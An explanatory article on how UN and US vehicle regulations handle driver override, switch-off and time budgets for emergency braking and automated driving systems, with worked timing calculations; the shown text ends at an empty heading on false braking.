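# Driver override and time budgets for human intervention in automated vehicle regulation

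## Who is driving, and what it means to override

Driver override is a driver's action on the brake, accelerator, steering wheel or another control that takes priority over what an automated system is doing. A time budget is the number of seconds between a system's warning, request or notice and the moment by which human action must take effect. Vehicle regulations use both to divide control between people and machines. Cars now on sale can brake for an obstacle before the driver reacts, hold a lane and a following distance, change lanes, and in a few models drive on a motorway while the person behind the wheel looks elsewhere. Regulators specify how a human can intervene in these functions, and often how long the human has to do so.

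Engineers and regulators define whether a person is driving by who performs the driving task and who watches the road. Their definitions contain no threshold in seconds.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest case is a brief emergency intervention. An advanced emergency braking system (AEBS) brakes when it detects an imminent forward collision. The driver is driving both before and after the system intervenes.

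Under supervised control, a system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the vehicle. The UN calls such a system a driver control assistance system (DCAS). Some let the driver take both hands off the wheel, and the car industry often sells these as "Level 2+".

Under unsupervised control, the system performs the whole driving task and the human does not have to watch while it is active, but may have to take over when the system requests it. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 work this way, and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), sets the standard for them. Demand has been weak. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only on approved German motorways in good weather. BMW is dropping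 it from the 7 Series this year, and S&P expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The broader term automated driving system (ADS) includes both these products and vehicles with nobody at the wheel. A 2026 UN regulation covers all ADS and, according to UN News (2026), requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human.

### Where the definitions draw the line

Most regulators take their terms from J3016, a classification that the engineering body SAE International publishes and has revised several times since 2014. The latest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps the six levels and rewords their short descriptions, roughly as follows.

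| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives the rest, supervises, intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises, intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Need not drive to keep risk down |
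| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Need not drive |

Under SAE International's J3016 standard, supervised control is Level 2 and unsupervised control starts at Level 3. Emergency braking has no level, because J3016 classifies only systems that drive "on a sustained basis", and a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. The 2018 edition already had this exclusion, so it is settled. A car with emergency braking can be at any level, depending on which other systems are engaged.

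SAE defines the levels by roles, meaning what the system's design expects of the human, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. It warns that the short descriptions of the levels are not the definitions. The human's actual behavior does not change the level. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. By the same logic, a Level 2 car does not become a Level 3 car when its driver looks at a phone for half a minute, however well it drives during that time.

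The UN rules draw the same line. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), negotiated at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs DCAS, and its introduction compares them with ADS. Both steer and control speed on a sustained basis. Only an ADS may let the driver disengage, because only an ADS can by definition manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed it) without further input from the driver. A DCAS performs part of the task while the driver does the rest and supervises, so the driver remains responsible for control of the vehicle throughout.

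These texts describe timing only in general terms, without specifying a number of seconds. In J3016's table of roles, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the driver of an assisted car "immediately" performs the entire driving task whenever that is required or desired. At Level 3, a human drives "following" an alert. The manufacturer and the regulator decide how many seconds may pass between the alert and the human's action, and a system that allowed four seconds and one that allowed forty could both fit the description.

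A distinction based on role is clear on paper but harder to maintain on the road. Andrei Bocharov and Marc Van Impe led the task force that drafted Regulation 171, as chair and secretary. In *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (2024), they describe two opposite ways for a Level 2 system to fail. The system may be so poor that the driver is constantly intervening, or so good that the driver stops supervising properly. In the second case, the driver's role is unchanged, but the driver may not be available to fill it. Much of the detail in the regulations, including many of the time limits, addresses this problem.

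### Who writes the rules and who checks the cars

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually known by its document code, WP.29, is the UN forum for vehicle rules. It sits under UNECE's Inland Transport Committee, but countries well outside Europe take part, and industry groups and other non-governmental organisations join the discussions. Six working parties prepare its texts. The relevant one here is GRVA, which covers automated, autonomous and connected vehicles.

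WP.29's regulations take effect through two main treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries choose which UN regulations to apply and may make them compulsory at home. They also recognise one another's approvals, so a model that passes in one country can be sold in the others that apply the same regulation. Bocharov and Van Impe counted 62 parties and 172 regulations in March 2024. The 1998 Agreement had 39 parties and 24 global technical regulations, which each party writes into its own national law.

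The 1958 Agreement uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. For a DCAS, the manufacturer applies to the authority with a description of the system and a representative vehicle. A technical service, a testing organisation the authority designates, runs the tests. If the model meets the requirements, the authority must grant the approval. The EU and Japan both use type approval.

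In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. So a time limit in a UN regulation can keep a car off the market in Germany, but it has no force in the United States unless a federal standard contains something similar. For example, S&P Global notes that the United States never formally prohibited hands-free driving, which let Tesla and others offer it while the driver stayed liable. Carmakers working under UN rules had to ask for it, and Bocharov and Van Impe list "hands-off" systems among the industry's main requests to the drafters.

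### The treaty behind the override requirement

The idea that a human must be able to overrule the machine predates all of these regulations. It comes from road traffic treaties, which govern drivers and their conduct and fall under a separate UN body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1). The Geneva Convention of 1949 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and its Article 8 says drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals" (quoted in Stanford CIS, 2012). The Vienna Convention of 1968 repeats both requirements in its Article 8. The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* record currently lists 91 parties to the Vienna Convention. The United States, Japan and China are not among them, though the United States and Japan are bound by the Geneva Convention.

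The 1968 Vienna Convention's rule that every driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle" predates lane-keeping software, and by 2013 it had raised doubts about ordinary driver assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* records a proposal that year from OICA, the carmakers' international association, to set terms for automated systems. This led to a new paragraph, Article 8(5bis), in force since 23 March 2016, which treats "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven" as compatible with the driver's duty of control if they meet either of two conditions. International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention* gives these as conformity with the UN vehicle regulations, or the driver's ability to override the system or switch it off.

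The treaty requires an override or an off switch only for a system that falls outside the UN regulations. A system that meets those regulations automatically satisfies the treaty, and WP.29's technical rules determine the form and timing of any override the driver gets.

Article 8(5bis) still assumes a driver. For vehicles that drive themselves, eight governments, including France, Sweden and the Russian Federation, proposed Article 34bis, and the UN recorded its acceptance in January 2022. Under the official text, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), a vehicle meets the Convention's requirement for a driver while it is using an automated driving system. The system must comply with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic legislation on its operation, but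 the article does not require an override. The article applies only in the territory of the country whose rules the system meets, so no country has to admit driverless cars because another has done so.

The sponsors' memorandum in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) states that Article 34bis applies only while an automated driving system is in use and does not extend to the systems in Article 8(5bis). The test is "dynamic control", which means carrying out all the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle, from steering and braking to monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres. Regulation 171 defines the term in nearly the same way and reserves dynamic control to the driver. A DCAS therefore cannot stand in for the driver under Article 34bis, even while it does all the steering and braking.

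How much of this the treaties needed is debatable. Smith (2020), in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, describes the relationship between the old driver requirements and automated vehicles as uncertain. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Road Traffic*, written as the UK prepared to ratify the Vienna Convention in 2018, maintained that neither convention prohibited automated vehicles, including those in which a person only chooses the destination. It also reports that WP.1 had agreed, without any amendment, that drivers may do other things while a vehicle system drives, provided these activities fit the system's intended use and do not prevent the driver from responding to a demand to take over. That reading also sets no numerical time limit. The treaty articles leave liability to national law when a handover goes wrong.

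### Override, deactivation and takeover

In Regulation 171, UNECE defines driver override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes on the system's assistance, using the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. An override is therefore not a permanent takeover. A driver who presses the accelerator to get closer to the car in front overrides the speed control, and the system may resume when the driver releases the pedal.

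Deactivation means switching the system off. Regulation 171 distinguishes "off" mode, in which the system cannot assist, from "stand-by" mode, in which it is on but produces no control output. The two can briefly feel identical to a driver because the car is not steering itself in either mode, but a system in stand-by can become active again.

The system, rather than the human, usually initiates a takeover. When an unsupervised system is reaching its limits, it issues a transition demand (researchers call it a takeover request), and the human resumes the whole driving task. The fallback user is the person who must be able to do this but doesn't have to supervise in the meantime. If nobody responds, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop.

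An unsupervised system also does not have to give up control as soon as a person asks. Slides from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, quote a line from the 2018 edition of J3016 under which an automated driving system "may delay a user-requested disengagement". This is reasonable because a passenger who has been looking at a screen may grab the wheel at a bad moment. But it means that the right to immediate control, which a supervising driver always has, can weaken at higher levels of automation.

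### Seconds and metres

Three measures of time recur in the regulations and experiments. The time budget, defined above, comes from a rule or a design. Takeover time is how long a driver needs between the request and the first deliberate control input. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed.

All three can be converted into distances by multiplying by speed. A car at 120 km/h travels 33.3 metres per second, so it covers 167 metres in a time budget of 5 seconds. If a stationary lorry is 100 metres ahead, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the lorry is moving away at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and the time to collision is 9 seconds.

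The time to collision at which a risk counts as imminent also depends on speed. Regulation 171 treats a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer avoid the crash. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 120 km/h and 5 m/s², that is 111 metres, so the risk from a stationary obstacle becomes imminent at a time to collision of 3.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the distance is 19 metres and the time is 1.4 seconds.

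A driver can respond within the time budget and still hit the obstacle, because the car keeps travelling at full speed while the driver takes over. Suppose a takeover request comes 5 seconds before a stationary obstacle at 120 km/h, and the driver first touches the brake after 3 seconds, with 2 seconds and 67 metres left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 8.3 m/s², which is hard emergency braking on a dry road and may be impossible on a wet one.

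## Emergency braking under UN rules: override within about two seconds

A car that meets UN Regulation 152 brakes without the driver's approval when a collision is imminent, and the driver can then override the braking. If the car is approaching a stationary car at 60 km/h, the warning, the braking and any override must all happen within about two seconds.

The regulation covers passenger cars (category M1) and vans (N1), mainly in urban driving. It is "if-fitted", meaning that it sets the standard for vehicles that have an AEBS, but each country decides whether to require one. The original text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), took effect in January 2020 and covered collisions with cars and pedestrians. The current version, the 02 series of amendments, adds cyclists. In August 2025 an act in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) moved EU type approval from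 the original text to the 02 series.

The table compares the 2020 text with the EU's Spanish edition of the 02 series, *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), which includes amendments up to September 2023. Most of the figures relevant to override are the same in both.

| Requirement for cars | 2020 text | 02 series |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for a car ahead | At least 0.8 s before braking, where the system can anticipate the collision | Same |
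| Warning for a pedestrian | No later than the start of braking | Same |
| Warning for a cyclist | None | No later than the start of braking |
| Minimum braking demand | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Highest impact speed from 60 km/h, stationary car | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Highest impact speed from 60 km/h, pedestrian | 45 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Highest impact speed from 60 km/h, cyclist | None | 40 km/h |
| Driver override | Any "positive action" | Same |
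| Manual switch-off, if the car offers it | Two deliberate actions, only up to 10 km/h, back on at the next ignition | Same, except that automatic engine restarts do not count |

### When the driver gets a warning

The regulation requires the 0.8-second warning only for a car ahead in the same lane, and only at closing speeds from which the system cannot avoid the crash altogether. The better the system, the smaller the range of speeds at which the driver is guaranteed this warning. A car that just meets the standard can avoid hitting a stationary car from 40 km/h, so its driver is guaranteed no early warning at that speed or below. A car with better sensors and brakes might avoid the crash from 60 km/h, in which case the requirement would not apply anywhere in the range for which the regulation sets impact speeds.

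When the system cannot predict a collision 0.8 seconds before it has to brake, for instance because another car cuts in, the 2020 text requires a warning immediately after detection, and the 02 series requires one no later than the start of braking. For pedestrians and cyclists, warning and braking may always begin together.

Under the 02 series, the warning must use at least two of sound, light and touch. Very short braking pulses, even above 5 m/s², count as a touch warning, so a driver may feel the car jolt before emergency braking itself begins.

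In 2026, Australia proposed dropping the 0.8-second figure, according to meeting papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects UN vehicle-rule documents. The carmakers' association OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA agreed and suggested applying the pedestrian rule to every case, so that the warning would be due no later than the start of braking. Australia withdrew the proposal in June after other participants raised safety concerns, and is now working with the UK and the two associations on clearer wording.

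### The timing at 60 km/h

Regulation 152 limits the speed at which a car may hit the target, which indirectly sets the latest moment braking can start. A car travelling at 60 km/h towards a stationary car on a dry road with good grip may hit it at no more than 35 km/h.

A car that slows from speed *v*₀ to speed *v*₁ at a constant deceleration *a* covers a distance of (*v*₀² − *v*₁²)/2*a*. Here *v*₀ is 16.67 m/s, *v*₁ is 9.72 m/s and *a* is the minimum of 5 m/s²:

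(16.67² − 9.72²) / (2 × 5) = 18.3 metres

Braking starts when the car is 18.3 metres from the target, which at 60 km/h is a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. The warning comes 0.8 seconds earlier, at 31.7 metres and a time to collision of 1.9 seconds. Time to collision assumes the car keeps its speed, so braking makes the actual impact slightly later. Losing 25 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, so the car reaches the target 2.2 seconds after the warning begins.

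This calculation unrealistically assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly and that the car brakes no harder than the minimum. If the force builds up evenly over half a second, braking has to start about 4 metres sooner, at a time to collision of 1.35 seconds. Harder braking can start later. Under the 02 series, a dry road has good grip if it allows a deceleration of 9 m/s², or the vehicle's maximum if that is lower. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² could wait until the target was 10.2 metres away and still slow to 35 km/h before hitting it. Its driver would get the warning only 1.4 seconds before the projected impact. The manufacturer's braking strategy can therefore change the time budget by half a second or more, and the car will still comply.

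The starting point changes little with approach speed. The next table shows the same simplified calculation for other approach speeds towards a stationary car.

| Approach speed | Highest impact speed | Distance when braking starts | Time to collision when braking starts | Time to collision at the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0 km/h | 12.3 m | 1.1 s | No early warning required |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 13.9 m | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
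| 50 km/h | 25 km/h | 14.5 m | 1.0 s | 1.8 s |
| 55 km/h | 30 km/h | 16.4 m | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 18.3 m | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Faster cars are allowed a higher impact speed, which keeps the time nearly constant. This allowance also means that a minimally compliant system starts braking after the collision is already imminent under Regulation 171's 5 m/s² test. A car at 60 km/h meets that test 1.7 seconds before impact, and a system that waits until 1.1 seconds can only make the crash less severe.

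### Why the car does not ask first

If the system needed the driver's approval and asked for it at the moment of the warning, the driver would have 0.8 seconds to notice the request, understand it and respond. If the answer came half a second late, the car would start braking 10 metres from the target instead of 18.3 and hit it at 48 km/h instead of 35.

Requiring the driver's approval would also fail in the cases where people want emergency braking. The introduction to Regulation 152 describes the braking as a response to a driver who has not reacted to the warning. A driver looking at a phone can't approve the braking, and one alert enough to approve it could usually just brake. The regulation therefore makes braking the default when the driver does nothing.

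Even an alert driver has little time to stop without the system's help. A vehicle braking at 9 m/s² needs 15.4 metres to stop from 60 km/h. The warning comes with 31.7 metres left, so the driver has 16.3 metres, or about one second, to get the brakes to full force.

The override is for cases where the system brakes when it should not, or where the driver has spotted a better way to avoid a collision, such as steering around the obstacle. A driver who wants to prevent the braking altogether has at most 0.8 seconds after the warning, and may have no time at all if a pedestrian or cyclist is ahead. After that, the driver can only cut short braking that has already begun, and at 5 m/s² the car loses 18 km/h in the first second.

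### What counts as a deliberate override

Under the United Nations regulation, the AEBS must let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver can do this by any "positive action" that "indicates that the driver is aware of the emergency situation". The clause gives two examples, operating the direction indicator and pushing the accelerator to the floor (kick-down). The regulation's introduction adds steering.

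The manufacturer decides which driver actions override the braking and gives the technical service a list of them, which goes into the test report. The clause sets no minimum pedal travel or force, and no limit on how long the car may keep braking after the driver acts. It also does not require the manufacturer to give the list to the driver. Two approved cars may therefore need different actions to release the brakes, and someone who has just changed cars may not know which one works.

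Whether the driver is "aware" is harder to establish, because a car can only infer awareness from the driver's use of the pedals, stalks and steering wheel. Kick-down can show that a driver intends to accelerate out of danger, but a frightened driver trying to brake can also trigger it by stamping on the wrong pedal. If the software treats that mistake as an override, it cancels the automatic braking when the driver most needs it.

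A separate UN regulation, Regulation 175 on acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE), covers systems that restrain the car when the driver appears to have pressed the accelerator by accident. So flooring the accelerator with an obstacle ahead can count as an informed decision under Regulation 152 and as an error under Regulation 175. Designers have to use other clues to tell the two apart, such as how fast the pedal moved or the car was going.

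Researchers are still studying those clues. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, no vehicle had a certificate under Regulation 175 by May 2026, and South Korea was still studying how quickly drivers press the pedal in error. Canada presented 14 real crashes caused by pedal mistakes, only a few of which would have triggered a system built to the regulation's requirements, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Fourteen crashes are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that the present criteria miss many real errors. Wider criteria would catch more errors but also block more drivers who accelerate deliberately. A driver stuck on a railway crossing, for example, may have good reason to press the accelerator hard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) records that the working group discussed unwarranted activation at junctions and railway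 crossings in September 2026.

Waiting for better evidence that a pedal press is deliberate also uses up distance. If the software held the brakes on for an extra 0.3 seconds to check, a car at 60 km/h would travel up to 5 metres, more than a quarter of the distance in which the braking takes place.

Other controls are less ambiguous, but some doubt remains. Few drivers operate the direction indicator by accident in a panic, but one who was already signalling a turn may not have seen the pedestrian in the side road. The clause leaves such cases to the manufacturer and the technical service.

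### Switching the system off

The drafters deliberately made deactivation much harder than override. Manufacturers do not have to offer an off switch. If they do, the driver must perform at least two deliberate actions to turn the AEBS off, at no more than 10 km/h, and the system comes back on at the next ignition cycle. Under the 02 series, a restart by the stop-start system does not count as a new cycle, so the AEBS stays off after a stop at a red light. A warning lamp stays lit while the system is off.

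In 2019, delegates were worried that misaligned sensors could make a system brake for no reason, so they allowed a switch to turn it off. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that GRVA accepted manual deactivation because it would take more than one action. But because of the 10 km/h limit, a driver whose sensor goes out of line on a motorway cannot use the switch until the car has almost stopped, and until then has to override each false activation separately.

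The car may also deactivate the system automatically, for instance in a car wash, while being towed or when driving off-road. The manufacturer must give the technical service a list of these situations, and the system must switch back on as soon as the situation ends.

In some cars, turning off electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, can automatically deactivate the AEBS too. Drivers sometimes turn ESC off, for example to get moving in deep snow. If one press of the ESC button were enough, drivers could bypass the two-action rule, so the 02 series requires at least two deliberate actions here as well. In April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) listed a proposal, which followed up an Australian paper, to add the same requirement to the original text and the 01 series, under which countries can still grant approvals. A parallel proposal to revise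 the 02 series wording went forward for a vote in June 2026.

The change covers the number of actions but not the speed. The 10 km/h limit is in the paragraph on manual deactivation, while deactivation through electronic stability control (ESC) is in the paragraph on automatic deactivation, which has no speed limit. On a literal reading, a driver could turn off emergency braking at 50 km/h by turning off ESC.

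While an automated function such as an ALKS controls the car's speed, the 02 series lets the manufacturer suspend the AEBS or change its braking and warning times without telling the driver. The vehicle must then avoid collisions at least as well as the AEBS does in manual driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), the June 2026 package would add special provisions for vehicles with an ADS.

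### Buses and lorries

UN Regulation 131 covers buses and heavier goods vehicles. The EU published the current version, also a 02 series, as the United Nations' *Reglamento n.o 131 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). Its approach to override goes back to the 01 series on EUR-Lex, whose introduction is almost identical to that of Regulation 152. The driver can take control at any time during the warning or the braking through a conscious action, such as steering or kick-down. Both introductions also caution that false warnings and false braking should not be so frequent that drivers switch the system off.

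Driver deactivation was contested when GRVA prepared the 02 series in January 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2022) reports that delegates worked for a week on requirements for collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, and on when drivers should be able to deactivate the system and whether to restrict that ability. The Czech expert supported the tighter standard but said it did not reflect the state of the art, since only some lorry makers could meet it and smaller ones had weaker ties to the big suppliers. That September, Germany's expert proposed changing the rules on when the system comes back on, for example at a new engine start (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R131*, 2022).

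Which of the two regulations applies depends on a vehicle's brakes as well as its weight. Buses in the lightest category, and heavier buses and lorries of up to 8 tonnes, may follow Regulation 152 instead if they have hydraulic brakes. A small lorry can therefore have the same override and switch-off rules as a family car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) summarises competing 2025 proposals from France and the UK on how countries should recognise approvals under this option. GRVA adopted the UK text in January 2026.

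### The dispute over false braking

In September 2025 France asked GRVA to look again at false activation and driver intervention. Its representative cited a fatal crash in Paris, media reports of cars braking for no reason, and hundreds of reports to the French market surveillance authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), OICA's representative replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking. The representative also pointed out that the car in the Paris crash had been doing 140 km/h in a city, and doubted that the AEBS rules were the main cause.

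The doubt about the Paris crash is reasonable, and hundreds of reports do not give a rate without the number of cars and the distance they covered. Some of the reports may also describe correct braking that puzzled the driver. The 2020 text of Regulation 152 requires designers to avoid automatic braking where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision", while the 02 series requires them to avoid it where there is no imminent risk of one. Braking for a real hazard that the driver had not seen could therefore be a fault under the older wording but not under the newer one.

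OICA's point about the accelerator is weaker. Pressing it usually stops the braking, but the driver has to know this and react in time. When the car brakes hard without an obvious reason, many people will brake or freeze instead of accelerating. An override also does not undo the speed already lost, which endangers a car following closely behind.

The rules may also leave a gap at high speed. Regulation 152 requires an AEBS to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h, and manufacturers may let it work at higher speeds. In the 2020 text, the requirements on false reactions and on driver override applied to any car with an AEBS. The 02 series applies them when the system is in use "within the prescribed speed ranges" (in translation). If that means the range up to 60 km/h, neither requirement applies at motorway speeds, where unnecessary emergency braking is arguably more dangerous than at lower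 speeds. The introduction still describes the driver as able to take control at any time.

The regulation also tests for late or weak braking more strictly than for unwanted braking. For late or weak braking, it sets out impact-speed tables, repeated test runs and a limit on failed runs of 10 per cent for cars and pedestrians and 20 per cent for cyclists. For unwanted braking, the manufacturer must show in a safety assessment that the design minimises it, including in a set of listed scenarios. The paragraph on false reactions sets no maximum number of false activations per kilometre.

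France held a workshop on AEBS reliability on 13 and 14 January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, 2026). A week later, GRVA discussed a broader plan from Germany and Japan for a new working group (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2026). Japan reported its lowest number of road deaths on record in 2025 and attributed this partly to AEBS. Canada had found that performance fell under some conditions outside the official tests and even varied with the colour of a pedestrian's clothes. OICA's representative warned that wider tests could bring more false positives, because a system that reacts to fainter signs of a pedestrian will also react to more things that are not pedestrians.

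WP.29 endorsed the AEBS2 informal group in March 2026. The group first met on 22 April, with Germany and Japan as co-chairs and about 50 people attending, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the group covers only cars and light vehicles, so Regulation 131 is outside its scope.

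The group's terms of reference on GlobalAutoRegs give it five tasks: to examine existing regulations, assess accidents, draft requirements for pedestrians at night, look for other performance improvements, and, for false activation, investigate only whether updated requirements are feasible. None of the tasks covers driver intervention, the other half of the French paper's title.

The group met in Tokyo in early November 2026 and agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. It also set a timetable for a 03 series of Regulation 152, which would enter into force in September 2028 with a transition of two to three years. That looks optimistic, since the terms of reference give the same month as the deadline for submitting the text to GRVA, and WP.29 would still have to vote on it.

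## Emergency braking under US rules: override, switch-off and false braking

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) requires new cars and light trucks to stop without touching the vehicle or pedestrian ahead in track tests. It bans a dedicated off switch and has no clause on overriding the brakes with the accelerator or steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard in May 2024, after Congress ordered the agency in 2021 to make emergency braking compulsory. Large carmakers must comply from 1 September 2029, though in November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing this by two years.

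Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to fit a low-speed AEBS to new American cars, and about 90 per cent of light vehicles built in 2022 had one, according to NHTSA's 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. But the promise covered speeds only up to about 40 km/h, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in faster crashes.

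### What the car has to do

The current eCFR text of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* applies to vehicles of up to 4,536 kg. It requires a system that warns the driver and brakes for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds.

| Obstacle | Car's speed, driver does not brake | Car's speed, driver brakes |
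|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No test |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No test |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No test |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No test |

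Under the US rules, any contact in any run is a failure. UN Regulation 152 allows some impacts at higher approach speeds and some failed runs. Some US pedestrian tests take place in near-total darkness, first with low beams and then with high beams.

The US tests of automatic emergency braking go no higher than 100 km/h. Between 100 and 145 km/h, the system must brake when a collision is "imminent", a word the standard does not define. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked for a definition. NHTSA declined in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, its November 2024 reply to petitions against the rule, and told manufacturers to use the plain meaning.

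NHTSA does not set a minimum interval between warning and braking either. The warning must not come after the braking, and beyond that manufacturers may choose the timing as long as their choice is not "clearly erroneous". The no-contact rule still implies a latest moment. If the brakes take *T* seconds to build up evenly to a deceleration *a*, a car needs roughly *v*²/2*a* + *vT*/2 metres to stop. In its petition, the Alliance treated 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²) and a build-up of 0.3 seconds as realistic. On those figures, braking for a stationary car has to start at these points:

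| Approach speed | Distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 18 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 s |

At 60 km/h, a car that only just meets the UN regulation, braking at a constant 5 m/s², also starts braking about 18 metres from the target, but hits it. So at that speed a car can meet the stricter American standard by braking harder, without braking sooner. At higher speeds it has to brake sooner, and carmakers' objections are strongest at those speeds.

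### Override by brake, accelerator and steering

Regulation 152 requires the system to yield to a driver's "positive action", such as flooring the accelerator. FMVSS 127 contains no such clause, and its tests don't cover what the car does if the driver accelerates or swerves. After the warning, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second and keeps the steering wheel almost still. Manufacturers can choose whether accelerating or swerving cancels the braking.

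The tests do cover the brake pedal. One second (±0.1 s) after the warning, a robot presses it hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without help from the AEBS. If the test car is travelling at 100 km/h and the robot starts to brake 48 metres from a stationary car, braking at 0.4 g would still leave the test car travelling at about 72 km/h on impact, so the AEBS has to supply the rest of the braking.

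In these tests, light braking by the driver does not override the system. This helps drivers who have noticed the danger but underestimated it, one of the groups the standard is meant to protect. It is less helpful when a driver brakes lightly on purpose because the car ahead is about to turn off the road. Toyota similarly argued in its petition that engineers can design a system to account for bends and parked cars, but not for what the driver in front intends to do.

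Steering raises a similar problem, which gets worse with speed. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves 2 metres across in 0.9 seconds at any speed, ignoring the time needed to turn the wheel, but the time needed to brake grows with speed. At 80 km/h, a car that must avoid contact has to start braking at least half a second before the last moment at which this driver could have steered clear. Toyota predicted that neither the driver nor the surrounding traffic would find such braking natural. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by releasing the brakes when the driver steers decisively. The tests don't penalise this, but manufacturers aren't required to do it.

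Drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, may get even less notice. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the car being tested does not have to give a collision warning while adaptive cruise control is on.

### The ban on an off switch

FMVSS 127 bars manufacturers from fitting a control that puts the AEBS into a mode in which it would fail the tests, whereas Regulation 152 allows a manual switch that works only at low speed. Police vehicles may have a secured switch. The system is also allowed to switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, in "tow mode", or when the driver activates another vehicle system that would interfere with it. It must come back on at the next ignition cycle unless the vehicle is still in low-range four-wheel drive.

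These exceptions apply at any speed. If a car's tow mode disables emergency braking, a driver who discovers this can use the mode as an off switch, which lasts until the next time the car starts.

The Alliance and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow a switch that turns emergency braking off. They listed situations in which the braking could be a nuisance or a danger, including racetracks, parades, off-road driving, support cars in cycling races, snowploughs, and a kayak on the roof that overhangs the windscreen. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and deactivate itself, and that a car built for public roads must meet road standards even if its owner also races it.

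Volkswagen also submitted data from more than 30,000 European cars that met Regulation 152. Across 12 million trips, only 0.2 per cent of the cars had their AEBS switched off more than ten times, and drivers turned it off on fewer than 0.005 per cent of trips, or about 600. Volkswagen argued that a switch would therefore reduce safety only slightly. NHTSA replied that American roads and driving habits differ from European ones, and cited the safety concerns that commenters had raised about switches.

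The reply is thin because it offered no American figures on how often drivers use a switch. But Volkswagen's data are ambiguous too. If few drivers use the switch, banning it would inconvenience few people. Low use may also reflect how awkward the European switch is, rather than how satisfied drivers are with the braking. The switch also affects pedestrians, who have no say in whether an approaching car has its emergency braking on.

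### The argument over false braking

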